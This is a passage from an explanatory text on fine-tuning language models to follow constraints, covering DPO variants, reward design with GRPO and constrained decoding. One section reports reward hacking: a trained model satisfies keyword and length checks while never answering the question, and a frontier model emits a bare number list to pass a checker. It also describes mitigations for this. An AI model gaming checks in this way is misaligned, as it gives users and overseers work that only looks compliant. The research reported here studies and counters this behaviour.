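$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

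Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the response has become more likely than under the reference model, and negative if less likely. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly change the weights most, and a pair's effect shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises further above the other's. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

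*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys the many variants of DPO that followed. KTO learns from single responses marked acceptable or unacceptable instead of pairs, and penalises bad responses more heavily than it rewards good ones. SimPO drops the reference model and compares responses by their average log-probability per token. ORPO also drops the reference model, and adds a comparison of odds to the SFT loss to combine imitation and preference training. The choice of variant may not matter much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) cites a comparison in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after a correction for the number of tests.

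### When the good response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which can grow even as both responses become less likely. Suppose both kettle descriptions start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers the faithful one to −22 and the one with the handle to −40. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −2.0, so the margin is 1.8 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to about 0.153. Yet the model is now about seven times less likely to write the faithful description.

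Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities sum to one, other text must have gained the probability that the two descriptions lost. The displacement is benign if that probability goes to another faithful description, and catastrophic if it goes to something much worse. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on one prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

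The same thing happened in safety training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, its refusal rate on those prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues attribute the preferred responses' loss of probability to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. When both responses are refusals, for example, training that lowers the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of similar refusals, including the preferred one. The researchers measured this similarity with a score called CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained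 probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Similarity of wording, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause, did not predict the losses.

This is a problem for anyone teaching a model constraints. A pair of responses that differ only in the invented handle isolates the constraint, but one would also expect such a pair to cause displacement. A developer can't tell from the wording alone whether it will, and would have to compute the score.

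Where the lost probability goes also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of almost every response and raises that of the one the model was already most confident about. If that response breaks the constraint, training makes the model more likely to produce it. Still, Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models, so displacement must often be harmless. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups have found that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning tasks, where only a few responses are correct.

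One remedy is to filter the pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, though it may be acceptable when pairs are easy to generate.

Another remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Yuan tested this combined loss on Qwen3.5-4B, using 549 pairs about financial filings. In most pairs, the chosen response was long and detailed, and the rejected one was shorter and vaguer. The chosen responses kept roughly their original probability, but over 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones.

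The side effects in Yuan's experiment varied by task. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy fell by half a point at extracting fields from a filing, 3.5 points at writing JSON tool calls, and 30 points at choosing one of five bare labels. The training pairs contained no label tasks, and a one-word label is very different from a long analytical answer. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so the cause of the damage is uncertain, but the term didn't prevent a large drop on a format missing from the training data.

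A third approach changes the penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO's loss can also be derived from a weaker problem, where the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, the penalty on a response is smallest when its probability is about 37% of its original value, so the probabilities of both responses can fall. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, moves the minimum back to the original probability. In effect, it increases $\beta$ for a response as the response becomes less likely.

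In the kettle pair, if the faithful description stays at −20, DPO has to push the other description down by 18 to reach a loss of 0.153. SquaredPO reaches the same loss after pushing it down by about 2.1, which leaves much less pressure to push it further.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. The DPO version won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data but only 34.7% after four. The SquaredPO version won 50.8% after one pass and 51.0% after four. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. A 51% win rate is barely better than no training, so this is evidence that SquaredPO prevents the harm from repeated passes, but not yet that it improves the summaries much.

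### Building pairs for a constraint

Song argues that many failures of preference training come from the data rather than the loss function. The survey divides preference data creation into three stages: response synthesis (where the candidate responses come from), preference evaluation (who or what judges them) and preference instantiation (how the judgments become training signals).

For the kettle, a developer might sample eight descriptions per fact sheet, run the same two checks as for SFT data, and pair a description that passes both with one that fails. The developer could instead score each description separately or rank all eight. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, compares each response's score with the average score of its group.

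The judge models used in the second stage are biased. Song lists three well-documented biases: judges favour responses from their own model family, longer responses, and whichever response comes first. Developers can reduce these biases by using a judge from another family, correcting for length, and showing each pair in both orders. The length bias is a particular problem for constraints, because if the judge keeps choosing the wordier of two acceptable descriptions, the model may learn to write up to the word limit or past it.

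Judges also make plain mistakes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, compared three ways of checking 108 responses to IFEval prompts, using the official checker as the standard. A judge model accepted 4 of the 27 responses that broke a constraint and rejected 29 of the 81 that met them all. Separate model-written scripts for each constraint accepted no bad responses and rejected 15 good ones. A single script for the whole prompt also accepted no bad responses, but it rejected 34 good ones. A model trained on pairs checked constraint by constraint followed 85.4% of test prompts, compared with 80.8% for a model trained on pairs checked by the judge.

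In the first stage, a stronger model's responses are good and easy to reuse, but they are off-policy, so the student learns to rank texts that it would rarely write. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that DPO gives no signal about a response that never appears in the data. For example, if the student calls every kettle "perfect for tea lovers", pairs about invented handles won't directly address that habit.

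Song describes two fixes: giving more weight to responses the student would plausibly write, or sampling from the student itself. Sampling takes more compute, and a weak student may produce few good responses. It also doesn't prevent displacement. The refusal pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment were on-policy, and they failed because the model's two attempts were so often alike. Pairs that mixed responses from many other models caused no displacement. Ideally, a pair would combine a mistake the student really makes with a clearly different response.

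### Changing the prompt instead of the response

When there are several constraints, it isn't always obvious which response should be preferred. Suppose one description is within the length limit at 52 words but invents a handle, and another is faithful but too long at 61 words. Preferring either one would teach the model to accept a violation.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) proposes keeping the responses and editing the prompt. If the edited prompt asks for about 50 words and "at least one detail that isn't on the fact sheet", the 52-word description meets both constraints and the 61-word one fails both. The loss also requires a larger margin when the two responses differ on more constraints.

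Editing the prompt also stops the model from ignoring the constraint, much as varied word limits do in SFT. Suppose two pairs contain the same 50-word and 80-word descriptions. The shorter one is preferred when the prompt asks for 50 words, and the longer one is preferred when it asks for 80. If the model ignores the number, any change that lowers its loss on one pair raises its loss on the other, so its average DPO loss can't fall below 0.693, the value for guessing.

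An early form of the idea appeared in *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which put target scores for qualities such as helpfulness in the prompt and preferred the response closest to the target. A response rated 3 out of 5 could therefore be preferred to one rated 5 if the target was 3. *IOPO* (2024) uses two prompts and two responses, and trains the model to prefer the matching combinations to the mismatched ones. GAPO, by Gu and colleagues, also belongs to this group.

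*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses edited prompts only to produce the rejected responses. Its dataset has about 31,000 prompts in Chinese and English, with an average of 7.8 constraints each. For every prompt, a strong model writes one response to the full set of constraints and three to edited versions, which drop half of the soft constraints, drop all of them, or reverse their meaning. The first training stage pairs all four responses only with the original prompt and teaches the model to prefer the first response to the other three. The second stage trains the model on the hard constraints, using automatic checks as the reward.

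The table gives the percentage of prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint, on the strict check where there is one:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 |
| SFT on the same dataset | 75.8 | 29.2 | 44 |
| DPO on the same dataset | 78.1 | 35.2 | 45 |
| First stage, one rejected response | 76.3 | 34.0 | 43 |
| First stage, three rejected responses | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 |
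| Both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 |

Three rejected responses worked better than one, including with a second model, Tulu3-8B. The first stage was meant to teach soft constraints, but the largest gains came on IFEval and IFBench, which test hard ones. On CFBench, where a judge also grades things like style, the first stage added only 2 points. Perhaps the model learned to follow constraints of every kind more closely. Splitting the constraints between stages also helped less than the full results suggest. Using both kinds of training on all the constraints together scored 84.5 on IFEval and 41.1 on IFBench, about 3 points below the full method on each. Hong and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

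Li and colleagues take the idea further in cross-relational preference learning, which trains the model on both the original and the edited prompt. They choose each edit by how it changes the set of acceptable responses. For example, if the original constraint is "45 to 55 words", changing it to "40 to 60" widens the set, and changing it to "48 to 52" narrows it. Changing it to "50 to 70" gives a set that partly overlaps the original, and "at least 80" gives one with no overlap.

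They then sample responses from each region. In the overlapping case, a 47-word description satisfies only the original prompt, a 65-word one satisfies only the edited prompt, and a 52-word one satisfies both. Under the original prompt, the 47-word and 52-word versions both beat the 65-word one. Under the edited prompt, the 65-word and 52-word versions both beat the 47-word one. Because the same text can win under one prompt and lose under the other, the model has to learn where the boundary lies.

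The researchers made 12,000 pairs from 433 IFEval prompts, with DeepSeek v3.1 writing the responses, and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared the result with AutoIF, a method in which a model writes both the instructions and the code that checks them, and passing responses are paired with failing ones. The figures are again percentages of prompts with every constraint met:

| Test | Before training | AutoIF | Cross-relational |
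|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 108 prompts kept for testing | 71.2 | 74.1 | 90.7 |
| IFBench | 26.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Edited prompts | 42.5 | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| FollowBench | 50.9 | 52.5 | 55.4 |

The large gain on IFEval is weaker evidence than it seems because the training and test prompts came from the same benchmark. When Li and colleagues built the pairs from IFBench's training prompts instead, the IFEval score was 82.2, still well ahead of AutoIF. On IFBench, the model trained on IFEval prompts led AutoIF by only 0.7 points, or about two prompts out of 294, and the lead was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. FollowBench is probably the fairest comparison because it includes soft constraints that the method never trained on. The lead there was 2.9 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Llama.

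The edited prompts come closest to testing whether the model has understood a constraint, because a model that understands a constraint should also be able to follow a changed version of it. Compared with the untrained Qwen model, accuracy rose by 9 to 18 points on edited prompts, depending on the type of edit, but rose most, by almost 20 points, on the prompts as people originally wrote them. When the Qwen model trained on its own responses instead of DeepSeek's, its IFEval score reached only 76.9.

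## Does training against automatic checks carry over to new constraints?

A developer who can reliably check a constraint doesn't need preference pairs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and STAIF uses it in its second stage. It needs prompts and checks but no example responses, so the developer doesn't have to find a teacher that already obeys the constraints.

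The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and the verifier gives response $i$ a reward $R_i$. The response's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. PPO trains an extra model to estimate what reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Tencent's UTU Team, 2025) uses GRPO partly because it doesn't need this extra model. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update, and usually the KL penalty too.

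Suppose the model writes four descriptions of the kettle, all of which use every fact. The reward could be the share of the three constraints that a description meets, or it could be 1 for meeting all three and 0 otherwise:

| Description | Constraints met | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 words, faithful | 3 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| 52 words, invented handle | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
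| 61 words, faithful | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 61 words, invented handle | 1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Partial credit gives the near misses a higher reward than the worst description, while all-or-nothing scoring gives them the same reward. Under either method, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the word "sturdy" in the first description is reinforced as much as the decision to stop at 52 words. If all four descriptions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

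### Who checks the soft constraints?

Ai2 trained Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, with RLVR on hard constraints only, and the gains were small. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) added soft constraints. Scripts check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers), judges everything else. A response scores 1 if it meets all its hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and it gets a second score for its soft constraints in the same way. The reward is the average of the two scores. The researchers used constraint back-translation to make 22,000 training instructions, which have an average of 6.2 constraints each.

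They first tested this division of labour on pairs of responses in which one response broke a constraint. When the constraint was hard, scripts picked the better response 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. When it was soft, scripts picked it 13.2% of the time and QwQ 48.1%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the much lower scores presumably mean that ties counted as failures. QwQ still missed about half the soft cases, which makes it a noisy source of reward for soft constraints.

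Noisy or not, it worked. Peng and colleagues trained the version of Tülu 3 that had been through SFT only, and then repeated the training with parts of the verifier removed:

| What the reward covered | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 63 |
| Hard constraints by script, soft ones by QwQ | 84.5 | 72 |
| All constraints by QwQ | 81.7 | 70 |
| Soft constraints only, by QwQ | 76.2 | 73 |
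| Hard constraints only, by script | 74.7 | 59 |

(The CFBench figures are comparable only within this table. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74 on the same scale, but 44 in the STAIF experiments.)

The full method beat the finished Tülu 3, which scored 79.7 on IFEval after training with about 271,000 preference pairs and RLVR. In the last two rows, rewarding only soft constraints raised the IFEval score by almost 8 points, even though IFEval contains only hard ones. Rewarding only hard constraints raised it by 6 points but lowered the score on CFBench, which also covers soft constraints. Learning to follow soft constraints therefore seems to have helped with hard ones, but not the other way round. The data may partly explain this, because about 78% of the constraints were soft, which left the scripts much less to check.

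The quality of the judge mattered a good deal. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason first, the IFEval score reached only 76.9. But QwQ's reasoning made it slow, and scoring each batch took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, or 80% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on QwQ's verdicts took 120 seconds on one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0.

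In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a specialised critic model. One model turns the instruction into a checklist, and the 14-billion-parameter critic then checks a response against every item in a single pass. The researchers trained the critic on verdicts from DeepSeek-R1, after filtering those verdicts with two other models and with scripts that corrected the word counts. Of the four filtering steps, the scripts contributed most. On four sets of test cases, the critic's average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed violations, was 0.866, compared with 0.857 for Gemini 3 Pro.

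Using the critic as the reward for GRPO raised the share of CFBench prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint from 46% to 59%. With QwQ as the judge instead, the share reached 54% and training steps took three times as long. Wen and colleagues also used the critic to pick pairs for DPO, which reached 52%. This suggests that GRPO works better than DPO with the same critic, although GRPO also used 32 responses per prompt, compared with 10 for DPO.

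### Adding constraints one at a time

When a prompt has five constraints, a weak model may fail so often that its groups contain little to learn from. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, split each such instruction into five versions, the first with one constraint, the second with two, and so on. The model can sometimes get the easier versions right.

The splits also provide labels for soft constraints without human annotation. If the third version adds "mention the guarantee last", a response to that version is labelled compliant and a response to the second version is labelled a violation. The second label is wrong if the response happens to mention the guarantee last, but human annotators largely agreed with the labels. A small reward model trained on them scores a group of responses in 0.3 seconds, compared with 35.7 seconds for QwQ, though QwQ's rankings match human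 rankings more closely.

Ren and colleagues developed the method for reasoning models, which they found worse at following instructions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, solved 51% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 7%. But the reasoning model scored only 61.7 on IFEval, compared with 73.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These two models differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers' training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself on written-out reasoning is a better test. That training lowered its IFEval score from 73.9 to 72.3 and its FollowBench score from 55.1 to 49.4.

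The new training raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval. The model reached 67.7 without the gradual versions and 67.5 without scripts for the hard constraints. In a later paper on the method, *Instructions are all you need* (2025), the same researchers describe reasoning and instruction following as distinct abilities and write that training one often harms the other. Here the harm was slight, since the model still solved 50% of the AIME problems. A newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 79.7 on IFEval before any of this training, so reasoning models are not always poor at constraints.

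The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than whether it reasons at all. The UTU Team found that asking ordinary models to think step by step could make them worse at following constraints, because they merely paraphrased the instruction and then answered. To fix this, the team trained the reasoning itself against the checks.

### A test with unfamiliar constraints

IFEval is a poor test of whether this training generalises, because its constraint types are public and developers often train on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, which is meant to test models on constraints they weren't trained on. The researchers collected constraints that people outside the team had tried on models, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept the ones that a short Python function could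 check.

The resulting 58 constraints include writing two statements for every question, using ten palindromes, and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Pyatkin and colleagues added them to unreleased prompts from real users, and human annotators confirmed that each prompt and constraint made sense together. The finished test has 300 prompts.

Models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because the researchers also chose constraints for their difficulty, and some, such as including ten palindromes, would be hard even for a model that had never been trained on IFEval's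 constraints.

Their training experiments are more informative. They wrote 29 further constraints for training, combined them with IFEval's, attached up to five or six to each prompt, and used GRPO with scripts as the only reward:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
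| OLMo 2 instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The skill does transfer to new constraints, as IFBench scores rose by 15 to 28 points in every case with a comparison score. But it transfers less far than the word "unseen" suggests, because some of the training constraints closely resemble the test ones. For example, one training constraint requires a palindrome, and one test constraint requires ten. Both sets also include a constraint that a given keyword must appear as a particular word of a particular sentence.

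The base models, which had not been fine-tuned before, did best on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning that a special prompt format encouraged. This fits the UTU Team's view, but these models also had a different starting point from the others.

Several choices about the data helped:

- **More constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six worked better than stopping at three, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two.
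- **More kinds of constraint.** Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out those on capital letters or detectable formats barely mattered, so the model could pick those up from the rest.
- **A wider range of numbers.** A model that practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse when tested on limits of 1 to 20. Practising a range that included the test values and went beyond them was at least as good as practising the test range itself.
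- **Rewriting as well as writing.** In some prompts the constraint arrived only after a first answer, which the model then had to revise. Mixing these in took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 45.9 to 54.8 on ordinary IFBench prompts.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. When both started from Tülu 3 after SFT, GRPO scored 85.8 on IFEval and DPO scored 76.9, while on IFBench they scored 28.6 and 25.2. When both started from the version after DPO, GRPO led by only 1.3 points on IFBench, or about four prompts. Most of GRPO's advantage was therefore on familiar constraints. The DPO pairs came from five other models, so the comparison is as much between off-policy and on-policy data as between the two algorithms.

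### Passing the check without doing the task

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models was asked how far a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to maximise profit. The response had to include at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections and keywords including "call", "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is similar to the copy-and-paste shortcut but cruder, and it is to be expected when scripts supply the whole reward. For example, a description of the kettle that only repeated the word "kettle" fifty times would pass the length check.

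The flower shop is an extreme case of a general tendency. Responses scored lower after training than before when GPT-4.1 graded them against the prompts with the constraints removed. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a general reward model. A response that passed a check gained a bonus if the reward model scored it highly and lost half a point if not. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench, where the score was 30, compared with 44.6 for scripts alone and 25.5 before training. They nevertheless describe the loss in instruction following as slight. Some of the loss may be due to shorter training, since this run had 1,100 steps and their runs typically had about 2,000.

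Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in frontier models. When asked for an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave one that three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes IFBench's check but was rated 2 by the judges. Among the models tested, those that complied more often tended to give worse answers. Ai2 released versions of its open OLMo 3 models from before and after RLVR, so the change can also be seen within single models. In all three pairs, the later version complied more often but gave worse answers.

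Yoon and colleagues explain what the reward leaves out with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\Pr(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ \Pr(c\mid x,y)\times\Pr(y\mid x),$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A script measures the first factor on the right, whether the response meets the constraints. Nothing measures the second, how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone, and that factor is tiny for fifty repetitions of "kettle".

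A model can raise the second factor with highly predictable text, including repeated phrases, so simply adding that factor to the reward doesn't work. The researchers' method, CALIF, sets a range instead. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. CALIF computes each answer's average log-probability per token, given the request alone, and uses the two averages as the lower and upper limits. During training, a response that passes a check gets a small bonus if its own average is within the limits, only the ordinary reward if it is below them, and nothing if it is above them.

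The table averages the results over five set-ups, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training | IFBench | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Scripts only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF keeps a little over 40% of the gain in compliance and all of the answer quality. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the improvement from scripts alone came from the model neglecting the task.

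### How far the skill carries

The *VERIF* experiments look more encouraging. Their training data covers five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style), and scores rose on most of IFEval's categories, including some outside those five. The model was trained only on single English prompts, but it also improved in other languages, in longer conversations and at following system prompts, which are standing instructions set by a developer. Its score on SysBench, which tests how well models follow system prompts, rose from 33.2 to 54.7.

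Part of the difference comes from the tests. IFEval's constraints are fairly ordinary, and Peng and colleagues' starting models could already meet many of them some of the time. The models' success rates rose by more than 20 points when they had 64 attempts at a prompt instead of one, so reinforcement learning only had to make good responses more frequent. In IFBench, the models almost never met many of the constraints. Before training, Tülu 3 satisfied 7% of the word-choice constraints, such as the alphabet rule.

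The rest of the difference comes from the reward. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on three benchmarks that grade responses against written criteria, many of them soft. Models trained against scripts alone beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF models did so in 40. Similarly, CFBench scores fell when Peng and colleagues rewarded only hard constraints. Training on checkable rules carries over to similar checkable rules, but a model seems to need some reward for the content of its answers to improve at following instructions in general.

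*VERIF* training raised Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' training lowered it to 21.3. This contrast does not establish that a model judge also prevents reward hacking, because the first run started after SFT and the second after DPO, and both ended with nearly the same score.

Developers in 2026 were using both scripts and model judges to check outputs. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, with generated checklists and a model judge, and substantially improved its IFEval score without any scripts. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, also rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points, although the training data contained no mathematics. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, still gives instruction following its own stage of reinforcement learning, with 14,000 synthetic prompts whose constraints Python can check.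 It targets combinations of constraints that mainstream models don't handle reliably, and also trains models to keep following instructions over a long conversation.

IFBench scores have meanwhile risen a lot. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped the test from its overall index in June because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. Five weeks before that, Ai2 had argued in an article that IFBench was not saturated. At the time, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of the overall index.

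In that article, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes such gaps to training priorities, since work on coding and tool use rarely also improves how well models follow complex instructions. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that some models may instead score lower because they put the request ahead of an awkward constraint. The compliance rate doesn't show which explanation applies, because IFBench's scripts never check whether the response answers the question.

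## How can a rule be enforced while text is being generated?

Training makes a model more likely to obey a rule but can't guarantee it, because a trained model still gives forbidden tokens some probability. Constrained decoding sets that probability to zero before sampling each token.

An early method was constrained beam search. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step instead of sampling just one, and the constrained version also ensures that certain words appear in the final text. Peter Anderson and colleagues used it for image captions in 2016. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work on machine translation as the forerunner of today's methods, which enforce whole grammars.

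### From a rule to a mask

Suppose the shop's database needs the kettle's power as a record such as `{"watts": 2200}`. A developer can write this rule as a regular expression, a pattern for strings: `\{"watts": [0-9]+\}`. It requires the text `{"watts": `, then one or more digits, then a closing brace.

A program compiles the pattern into a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows labelled with the characters that lead from one state to the next. The opening leads to a state that allows only a digit. The first digit leads to a state that allows another digit or the closing brace. The brace leads to an accepting state, where the record is complete and the response must end.

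The automaton reads single characters, but a token can contain several. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, handle this by building an index before generation starts. Their program runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from every state and records which tokens get through. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a valid token as one that leads to a live state, meaning a state from which some path reaches an accepting state. During generation, the program only has to look up the current state in the index, which is much faster than checking the whole vocabulary at every step.

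Each step of generation then goes like this:

1. The model computes its next-token distribution.
2. The program looks up the tokens that the current state allows.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and samples a token.
5. It moves the automaton forward by that token's characters.

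Here are the steps for the kettle's record. The probabilities are invented, and the whole opening counts as one token. $Z_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $t$.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | $Z_t$ | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"watts": ` 0.30, `The` 0.45, `Sure` 0.25 | 0.30 | `{"watts": ` 1 |
| `{"watts": ` | `22` 0.50, `18` 0.10, `"` 0.40 | 0.60 | `22` 0.83, `18` 0.17 |
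| `{"watts": 22` | `00` 0.90, `}` 0.04, ` W` 0.06 | 0.94 | `00` 0.96, `}` 0.04 |
| `{"watts": 2200` | `}` 0.80, ` W` 0.20 | 0.80 | `}` 1 |

At the second step, the model gives a quotation mark a 40% probability because it would often write the power as text ("2200 W"), but the mask rules out the quotation mark.

JSON and programming languages allow brackets to be nested to any depth, which a finite automaton can't track. For these, developers write a context-free grammar, and the program uses a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record the open brackets. The stack makes it harder to prepare an index in advance. However, the validity of most tokens depends only on the top of the stack, so *XGrammar* (2024) precomputes those cases and checks only the few remaining tokens against the full stack.

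AI agents add a further difficulty because one request may offer a model hundreds of tools, each with its own format. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a tag that names a tool, then apply that tool's grammar. Their engine adds almost no delay, and they have built it into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. However, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other software for enforcing grammars often crashed or produced incorrect output.

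Even a correct mask can fail if generation has a token limit. A model that keeps adding digits to the wattage breaks no rule at any step, but the record is invalid if the model reaches the limit before it writes the closing brace. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens, and about 5% of the outputs generated with an ordinary mask were invalid. Their stricter mask, which allows a token only if the automaton can still finish within the remaining tokens, made every output valid. Generation took 10% longer than with no mask, compared with 8% longer for the ordinary mask.

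### How masking distorts the probabilities

If $A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at step $t$, masking samples from

$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Z_t}\quad\text{for }x_t\in A_t,\qquad Z_t=\sum_{a\in A_t}p(a\mid x_{<t}).$$

Multiplying over all steps gives the probability of a whole valid text:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\prod_t Z_t}.$$

In the table, the model's own probability for `{"watts": 2200}` is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.108. The product of the $Z_t$ is about 0.135, so masking produces this record 80% of the time.

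A developer who wants valid output would ideally get what the model writes when it happens to obey the rule. That means conditioning on validity:

$$p(x\mid\text{valid})=\frac{p(x)}{Z},$$

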